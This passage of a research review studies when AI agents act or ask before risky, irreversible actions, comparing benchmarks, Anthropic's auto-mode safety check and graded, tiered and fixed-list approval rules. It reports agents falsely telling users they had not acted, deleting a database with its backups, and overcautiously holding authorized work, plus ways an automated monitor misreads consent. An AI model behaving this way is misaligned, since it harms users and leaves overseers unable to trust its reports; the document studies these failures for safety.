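Most of the models became more reluctant to act when an error would be more serious or harder to undo. They also seem to have reacted more to consequences than to alarming words. In six further sets of scenarios, Pochampally varied the wording and the consequences separately, for instance by changing "remove" to "permanently delete" or a disposable cache file to a thesis. In the set about cleaning up files, more serious consequences lowered how often the models acted by 28 points on average, while the wording changed it by 2.

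Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the exception. It acted equally often in the higher-stakes and lower-stakes halves of every pair, yet it agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model did, on 73.4% of the scenarios. It acted 43% of the time and the annotators favored acting in 46% of cases, so it was about as cautious as they were overall, even though it didn't become more cautious when more was at stake. Pochampally made the same point with a deliberately crude rule that looks for risk words and phrases about missing information. The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A company that checks only how often an agent agrees with people could therefore approve one that ignores the stakes.

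Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to any model, with effects ranging from a 16.7-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. This is worrying because disclosures are among the hardest mistakes to undo.

The figures for individual models are imprecise. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When those pairs were excluded, the effect of stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The twelve pairs for each feature came from only three kinds of situation. Across five equivalent formats of the question, the rate of acting varied by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, about as much as raising the stakes had changed GPT-OSS-20B's rate.

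It is also unclear how much a good agent's behavior should change. The three annotators, all computer-science students, agreed only moderately about when a model should act, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pairs don't put dollar values on the errors, so the results show whether a model's threshold moved in the right direction but not whether it moved by the right amount.

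### Judging a risk and acting on it

All ten models asked less often when they had to do the work than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. Every task with tools gave the models a way to ask the user, but other differences between the two settings could explain the drop. When judging, a model saw the proposed action and a list of responses that included asking for permission, whereas when acting it had to work out the action for itself and nothing mentioned permission.

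An earlier paper, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap for dangerous actions. It tested nine models in three ways on the same 328 cases. The models recognized the danger more than 98% of the time from a general description of a risky action, and 60% to 88% of the time from a detailed record of an agent taking it. When put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they behaved safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

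The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers chose cases where an agent had already done something risky and counted only a perfect safety score as a pass. The models were also much older than those in Pochampally's test. Still, all three tests used the same cases, so ignorance of the risks can't explain the gap.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looks for the cause inside three open-weight models. When the models chose an action, their internal states still contained information that predicts whether it was unsafe. Some changes to those states reliably pushed a model toward judging that an action should be blocked, but they shifted its preference for taking the action much less than changes that targeted the preference directly. In these models, at least, teaching the agent to recognize high stakes might do little to change its behavior.

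When an agent fails to act on its own judgment of risk, a separate check can use that judgment. Tang and colleagues had the same model review each proposed action based on a general description of the situation and send risky ones back to the agent. This raised the share of cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled safely from 18% to 80%, while adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions raised it only to 55%.

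### Too cautious about some work, too bold about other work

*SteerBench-Work* points to the opposite problem, excessive caution. In each of its 106 scenarios, which draw on public incidents, the model must either let a proposed action proceed or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings, the models held authorized work in 28.1% of the cases that should have proceeded, but let unsafe work through in only 1.0% of the cases that should have been held.

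In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, using a method that a legal check has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In a companion scenario, the agent is about to send one notice to one person, with signed confirmation that the debt is lawful and the records match, and 24 of the 30 wrongly held it. Across all companion scenarios, the models were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the incidents themselves. They seem to have reacted to the kind of action and given too little weight to evidence that it was safe. In terms of the threshold formula, their doubt stayed high when the facts should have lowered it.

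The size of this bias depends on who decides the right answers. When the majority view of three independent raters replaces the benchmark's own labels, the rate of wrongly held work rises to 41.1%, while the gap between incidents and companions shrinks from 34.6 points to about 4. The cases where the model should proceed may also be harder. The single prompt used throughout also instructs the model to ask when a step is materially risky, for example because it is external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice fits that description even after it has passed every check, so some of the models may have been following their instructions.

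Pochampally's models were overcautious about as often, failing to act in 19% to 29% of the cases where the annotators would have acted. But they were much more often too bold, acting in 20% to 59% of the cases where the annotators would not have. The most likely explanation is that the unsafe actions in *SteerBench-Work* resemble well-known disasters, while Pochampally's scenarios are everyday requests with unclear limits, which are mostly what an agent tidying a file store faces.

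*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 tasks that required tools. Each task has one version that the agent should complete and another, with a single change, in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly for 59.5% of the tasks. On average, models completed 80.6% of the versions they should have completed, but held back in only 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked.

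The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved steps such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that asked only for a report. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't treat a change to the outside world as a reason for caution. Pochampally's matched pairs suggest otherwise, and they suit the question better because the two groups of tasks in *AgentAbstain* differ in much more than whether they change something. Many changes are also easy to reverse.

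The individual failures are more worrying than the averages. Seven models canceled a flight before finding that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have held back), the agent took the action and then told the user it had not. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged partway through the task, the agent had already seen the warning sign. A better estimate of the stakes would not have helped an agent that canceled the flight before checking.

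### When the penalty for an error changes

Another way to look for a threshold is to raise the stated penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model answers less often. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on three sets of questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost the stated number of points, and declining to answer scored zero. Like an agent with nobody to ask, the model could only answer or decline. It should answer if it is at least 50% sure when the penalty is 1, but only if it is at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

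The models hardly changed their behavior as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. They kept answering almost every question, even those they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and applied the correct threshold themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On the hardest questions, this raised every model's score, but all the scores were still below the zero that a model would earn by never answering. The correct threshold couldn't make up for the models' overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported an average confidence of 89%, and its stated confidence was off by about 50 percentage points on average.

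*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating in the instructions how confident a model must be to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this idea on 12 versions of small open models. With a required confidence of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

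Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. A developer who added the line and saw the model decline far more often might conclude that it was following the threshold, when it was only reacting to the wording.

Larger models do somewhat better. In earlier work that Moon reviews, four frontier models declined to answer more often as the required confidence rose, but at the 75% and 90% thresholds all four scored worse than if they had never answered. Training can also help. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained on logic puzzles under different penalties learned different patterns of declining. But when Moon trained a model on some thresholds, it did not reliably follow new ones. The model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained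 did follow new cost ratios, but they had given it an accuracy figure for each case.

These are quiz questions, so a wrong answer destroys nothing. Most of Pochampally's models did respond when the file at risk was a thesis instead of a cache. So models may react more readily to a description of what could go wrong than to a number that stands for it, although the studies used different models and nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

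### Grading a million actions

Direct tests of how accurately models judge reversibility seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the largest set of such judgments. Claude graded 998,481 tool calls (single steps such as running code or sending a message) made by customers' agents. It scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and judged only 0.8% of the calls irreversible. If that is right, requiring agents to ask before every irreversible action would interrupt about one call in 125.

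Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' data for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat their figures for human involvement as upper limits. The article gives no accuracy figure for the irreversibility labels and puts the validation details in an appendix.

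Claude labeled only about 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, as irreversible, so it must have wrongly given that label to fewer than 1% of the reversible actions, since 1% would be about 9,900. But we can't tell from the 0.8% how many irreversible actions Claude missed. If it missed half of them and raised no false alarms, the true share of irreversible actions would be 1.6%.

Claude also graded each call in isolation, so a call that looked harmless may have been the first step of something harmful. It couldn't always tell a real action from a test, and a trading agent's orders may have been simulated. Definitions of reversibility also vary. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, while Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, so an agent's label could be right on one scale and wrong on another.

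The risk scores can't replace *L* in the formula, because the researchers intended them only for comparing actions. Responding to fire emergencies and deploying bug fixes to live web applications both averaged 3.6. A $200,000 loss is 10,000 times as large as a $20 loss, and a scale from 1 to 10 can't show that difference unless each step stands for a large multiple of the one before.

In the same article's sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic's coding agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can recognize some of its own uncertainty. But a task's complexity doesn't determine how much harm it could do, and only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

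### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

An agent can judge the danger correctly and still act when it shouldn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automated check that reviews its coding agent's riskier actions in place of a human. When tested on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17% of them.

In most of the misses they examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

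With only nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and the finding about consent rests on even fewer cases. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out mistakes nobody noticed.

In these cases the error was in *p*, which includes the chance that the user would have said no. A low threshold for asking gives some protection against this error. If the force-push could destroy $2,000 of a colleague's work, the agent should ask first even when a check puts the chance of the user's consent at 95%. The check doesn't need to judge the user's intentions perfectly, as long as it requires much stronger evidence of consent when the damage would be severe.

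Requiring stronger evidence for everything would stop too much ordinary work. The check has a fast first stage that leans toward blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous cases but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the dangerous cases and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions. The developers also tried rewording the check's instructions to fix the problem with consent, but every fix they found made the check worse overall.

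They don't report trying the stricter first stage on irreversible actions alone. If such actions are as rare as Claude's grading suggests, this would add few interruptions, but it would protect users only if the check reliably identified them.

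## Should an agent compute a threshold for each action or follow fixed rules?

The formula *p\** = *c*/*L* gives every action its own threshold, but an agent that misjudges *L* will use the wrong one. A company can rely less on the agent's judgment by deciding in advance which actions need approval.

In a *graded* design, the agent or a separate program calculates a threshold for each action. In a *tiered* design, the company sorts actions into a few classes and treats every action in a class alike. In a *fixed-list* design, the agent must ask before certain actions, such as permanent deletions, no matter how sure it is.

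| Design | Asking threshold as stakes rise | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Falls smoothly | Estimates of doubt and error cost for every action, and of the reviewer's error rates | A bad estimate gives a bad threshold, and nobody may notice |
| Tiered | Falls in steps | The right class for each action | Very different actions share a class, or an action lands in the wrong class |
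| Fixed list | Drops to zero for listed actions | A complete list that describes actions by their effects | Dangerous actions are missing from the list, and harmless ones are on it |

The rule that Armesto and Kolb propose is general enough to cover all three. An agent may take an action *a* by itself if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)).

The conditions are that the agent has understood the request, relies on evidence it is allowed to use, follows a permitted method and has the authority to act. *R*(*a*) is the action's severity, and *α* is the required confidence, which must never fall as severity rises. In the file store, *α* is 1 − *c*/*L*. It can also rise in steps, which gives tiers, or jump to a level no agent can reach, which gives a fixed list. Armesto and Kolb offer the rule as a framework for research and have not tested which form of *α* works best.

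### Rules that developers have published

Most published rules combine a fixed list with a single confidence threshold. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent escalates to a human if any of these is true:

- its probability of success is below *τ*, the confidence threshold
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions
- the action costs more than the agent may spend alone.

Using the same threshold *τ* for every action that isn't on the list amounts to assuming that errors in those actions are all equally harmful. For listed actions, the rule amounts to assuming that any error would be infinitely harmful.

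*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol through which agents find and contact people. An agent contacts a human if its confidence in the next step is below a set level, or if the step has irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. It also contacts a human if it is stuck, meaning that it is repeating itself in a loop or has used up its allowance of reasoning steps. This third trigger has no counterpart in the threshold formula, but it could catch an agent that doesn't recognize its own confusion.

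A simulated repair of an online checkout service illustrates the protocol. The agent can't tell which of two configuration files is active, and its confidence in each is below 80%, so it asks an engineer. It then asks permission to restart the service, because restarting is on the list of actions that require approval. If a question costs $2, requiring 80% confidence implies that an error costs $10, which is far too little for a live checkout. The second question partly makes up for this, because the engineer sees the changes before approving the restart. A single example doesn't show how often the triggers would fire at the right time.

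*Think Before You Act* (2026) has a stricter rule that requires an agent to get human confirmation for every irreversible action, even one that seems to comply with all its other rules. The agent must also ask when it is unsure whether an action is allowed.

The auto mode that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code, has three tiers:

1. The agent may use tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and any specific actions that the user has chosen to allow.
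2. It may edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project folder, goes to an automated check.

Auto mode's check compares the action with more than twenty block rules, a few exceptions and what the user has asked for. One group of rules covers irreversible losses, such as overwriting a project's history or deleting cloud storage in bulk. A blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to do the job instead of asking a human. The human hears about the problem only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

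The second tier's safety depends on version control. If a developer hasn't yet saved a file's latest changes there, the agent can permanently overwrite them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's government framework for AI agents includes case studies that sort actions into tiers by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent may not take actions in the highest tier at all. This fits the earlier result for the $200,000 folder, where a fallible reviewer's approval wasn't enough to justify deleting it.

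Many companies and governments now agree that people should make decisions at set points that match an action's risk and reversibility, and that an agent should earn more freedom through a good record. Tiers like these put both ideas into practice. An agent can earn that freedom fairly quickly in the lower tiers, but verifying a very low threshold takes so many error-free decisions that companies may never be able to relax the rules for the highest tier.

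### What lists and tiers get wrong

A list of tools or commands can miss what an action does. The sample program in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* marks each tool as needing approval or not. But in one of Pochampally's examples, one setting determines whether a tool moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The agent would ask about both actions if the company marked that tool, and about neither if it didn't. The sample program also runs marked tools without approval if the developer forgets to connect a way of reaching a human.

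Anthropic ran into a related problem with users' own settings. Some users had given the agent permission to run any Python script, and a script can do almost anything. Auto mode drops the broad permissions that its developers know about, but they concede that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The automated check therefore judges actions by their effects, including the effects of any script the agent writes and runs, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

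Several permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden one. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. In the file store, an agent might move a folder to the trash on Monday and empty the trash on Friday. If the list covers only the command for permanent deletion, the agent will have permanently deleted the folder without asking anyone.

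Lists can also be too broad. If the agent sees a 0.05% chance that permanently deleting a $20 folder is a mistake, the expected loss is one cent, but a rule that requires asking before every permanent deletion makes it spend $2 on a question.

Tiers reduce this waste but don't remove it. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, the best threshold depends on the cost of an error, so a threshold shared by a whole tier must be wrong for most of the actions in it. Suppose a tier covers folders worth $200 to $20,000 and uses the 0.1% threshold that suits a $2,000 folder. The agent could then delete a $20,000 folder without asking at an expected loss of almost $20. If the company instead uses the 0.01% threshold that suits the most valuable folder, the worst result is a needless $2 question. Tiers also make the agent's job easier, because it only has to place each folder within a hundredfold range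 of values.

### Evidence for grading

Wang and colleagues, whose proof covered agents that act on stored facts, also built a graded system called AMV-GUARD. For each step that would change something, the system identifies the stored facts the step depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. It then works out whether any available check is worth running, given the loss if the step goes wrong. It recalculates after each check and finally approves or stops the step.

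They tested it on 640 cases from the ToolSandbox environment, each with three sets of simulated check results. In many cases, they had changed the simulated world after the agent stored its facts. Except in the cost column and the last column, the table leaves out a few cases in which the agent had proposed the wrong action from the start.

| Policy | Approved a harmful action | Average cost of checks | An approved action went ahead | Completed the task |
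|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Static policy | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-GUARD | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-GUARD spent 33.9% less on checks than the static policy. Both used the same estimates of doubt and loss, and they differed only in that AMV-GUARD reconsidered its choice of checks after each result. The 33.9% therefore measures the benefit of reconsidering, not of adjusting checks to the stakes.

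The policy that always checks is closer to a fixed rule. It used more resources than AMV-GUARD and still approved many harmful actions, because after running every available check, it usually went ahead without weighing the remaining risk. A rule for when to check must also specify what to do if the result is inconclusive.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the falling threshold directly by changing only the size of the loss and keeping the action and the evidence the same. AMV-GUARD ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it let no harmful action through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let one through 64.2% of the time.

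In the medium-loss cases, however, AMV-GUARD let harmful actions through 64.2% of the time, because it calculated that more checks weren't worthwhile. That may be right if the losses are moderate. But if someone had mislabeled high-loss cases as medium, AMV-GUARD would have treated them the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong loss figure can shift the line between acting and declining without anyone noticing, and recommend that companies document and audit any figures they set by hand.

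The accuracy of the uncertainty estimates mattered just as much. When AMV-GUARD used the raw confidence figures, it ran no checks and approved a harmful action in 65.8% of cases, almost as often as with no system in place. After Wang and colleagues corrected the figures using records of past errors, it approved no harmful actions. With only a tenth of those records, it approved a harmful action in 3.4% of cases. A company without such records probably shouldn't start with a graded design.

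The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where only the core of the system carried over. AMV-GUARD's checks cost 21.3% less than the static policy's, but it completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the static policy, and it approved a harmful action in 7.9% of cases. With only 100 tasks, these differences are uncertain. The policy that always checks approved slightly fewer harmful actions, at 6.3%, but completed only 11% of tasks.

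These checks mostly query software tools, such as a contact list, instead of people. Software doesn't get tired after fifty questions, and a lookup is far less disruptive than interrupting a person. The savings therefore don't show that a graded design would cut questions to humans by a third. The checks also didn't prevent every kind of harm. When Wang and colleagues included cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or planned badly, 7.0% of AMV-GUARD's runs in ToolSandbox still ended in harm.

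### Evidence for written rules

Models that respond unevenly to stakes can still follow instructions very well. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy determined whether to act or ask. GPT-5.6 Luna made every decision correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.3%. These scores average a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask. The same Gemini model had acted equally often whether the stakes were high or low.

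The models made only six errors. All were needless questions prompted by details, such as a legal hold, that weren't reasons to ask under the policy. All three models were correct on each of the 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer service test.

Pochampally's test shows that models can apply a clear rule in simple cases when they are given the relevant facts, but not that they can find those facts themselves. In a real file store, an agent told to ask before deleting the only copy of a contract must first find out that the folder holds a contract and that no other copy exists.

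Models often ignore numerical thresholds, so a company could calculate the threshold itself and give the agent a rule in words. "Ask before deleting anything from the legal folders" is probably easier to follow than "ask if your doubt is above 0.001%", and an employee can check whether the agent followed the first rule.

### A fixed rule against a tenfold error

Suppose a question costs $2 and the reviewer never errs. One agent must always ask before permanently deleting a folder. A second agent calculates its own threshold for asking but values a $2,000 folder at $200, so its threshold is 1% instead of 0.1%. The table shows the average cost of each approach, which is either the cost of the question or the expected loss from deleting without asking.

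| Doubt | Agent that always asks | Agent with *L* ten times too low | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $2 | $1 | The second, by $1 |
| 0.1% | $2 | $2 | Equal |
| 0.5% | $2 | $10 | The first, by $8 |
| Just under 1% | $2 | Almost $20 | The first, by almost $18 |
| 5% | $2 | $2 | Equal, because both ask |

The fixed rule is better when the doubt is between 0.1% and 1%. Below 0.1%, the graded agent is better despite its mistake, and just above 1%, the two agents do the same thing.

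When an agent handles many folders, the result depends on how its doubt varies between them. Suppose it has a 0.05% doubt about 900 folders and a 0.5% doubt about another 100. The fixed rule of asking about every folder costs $2,000. The agent that undervalues the folders deletes them all without asking, at an expected loss of $1,900. An agent with the right value for *L* would ask about only the 100 more doubtful folders, for a total expected cost of $1,100. The fixed rule beats the mistaken agent only if the average doubt is above 0.1%.

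If an agent underestimates *L* by a factor of *k*, the mistake costs at most (*k* − 1)*c* per action, which is $1,998 for a factor of 1,000. The fixed rule wastes at most the $2 cost of the question. It is therefore most useful for actions whose stakes the agent might misjudge badly, such as deleting the only copy of an unfamiliar archive. For routine folders, where the company has good records of past errors, the rule probably isn't worth the cost of asking.

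If a reviewer stops 80% of wrong deletions and 5% of right ones, and deleting has a $50 benefit, the fixed rule is better between about 0.28% and 2.8%. But a rule that produces many questions can tire the reviewer. Above 1%, where both agents ask, the graded agent may therefore do better, because its reviewer sees fewer questions and may catch more errors.

A company can combine the two designs by making the agent ask a human if its doubt is above the calculated threshold or if the action is on a short list. The list should contain the actions whose stakes are hardest to estimate, rather than every irreversible action.

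### Changing the action instead of asking

Often the agent can avoid asking a human by choosing an action that is easier to undo. Moving the $2,000 folder to the trash, for example, cut the error cost to $109.50. When a job requires permanent deletion, the agent can make a backup first.

Let *b* be the cost of making the backup and *L′* the error cost once it exists. Deleting the folder directly has an expected loss of *pL*. Making a backup first costs *b* + *pL′* on average, and asking a reviewer who never errs costs *c*. The backup is the best choice when

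*b*/(*L* − *L′*) < *p* < (*c* − *b*)/*L′*.

Suppose a backup costs 25 cents, and there is a 98% chance that someone notices a wrong deletion and restores the folder, which takes $20 of staff time. *L′* is then $59.60, and making the backup is the best choice when the agent's doubt is between about 0.013% and 2.9%.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 folders with varying doubts, if each folder is worth $2,000 and can't be backed up, the agent should ask a human about 100 of the folders, and the questions and expected losses total $1,100. If the agent can make backups, it should ask only about the 20 folders with a 30% doubt, and the total falls to about $360.

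Backups also reduce the loss when an agent misjudges the stakes. If the system makes a backup before every deletion, an agent that values a $2,000 folder at $200 loses at most about $3 per folder from that mistake, instead of $18. "Always make a backup before permanent deletion" is a fixed rule too, but it costs 25 cents instead of $2, takes none of the reviewer's attention and doesn't require the agent to estimate anything.

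When no backup can help, the agent can *stage* the action by preparing everything except the irreversible step. Armesto and Kolb suggest that an agent might draft a message without sending it, or isolate an infected computer without deleting its data. In their main example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must ask above that limit. It may hold a fare while it waits for approval, but must release the hold if approval doesn't come. Staging lets the agent do most of the work before it asks, and gives the human something concrete to review.

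Agents sometimes choose a safer action without being told to. Two reviewers checked 200 of the tool calls in Pochampally's experiments and found six in which the model had done something narrower or safer than the test expected. A benchmark that rewards only exact matches would count these as failures, so training agents on its scores could discourage useful behavior.

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in nine seconds. The undo feature also has to reach back far enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a rollback that reverses the agent's last *k* actions, but this can't undo a mistake if the agent has taken *k* or more actions since making it.

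Some tasks can't be done reversibly. Moving files to the trash doesn't free any disk space until someone empties it. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, keeping a backup defeats the purpose of deleting it. If the task is to send a confidential file outside the company, the most an agent can do reversibly is prepare the message and leave a person to send it.
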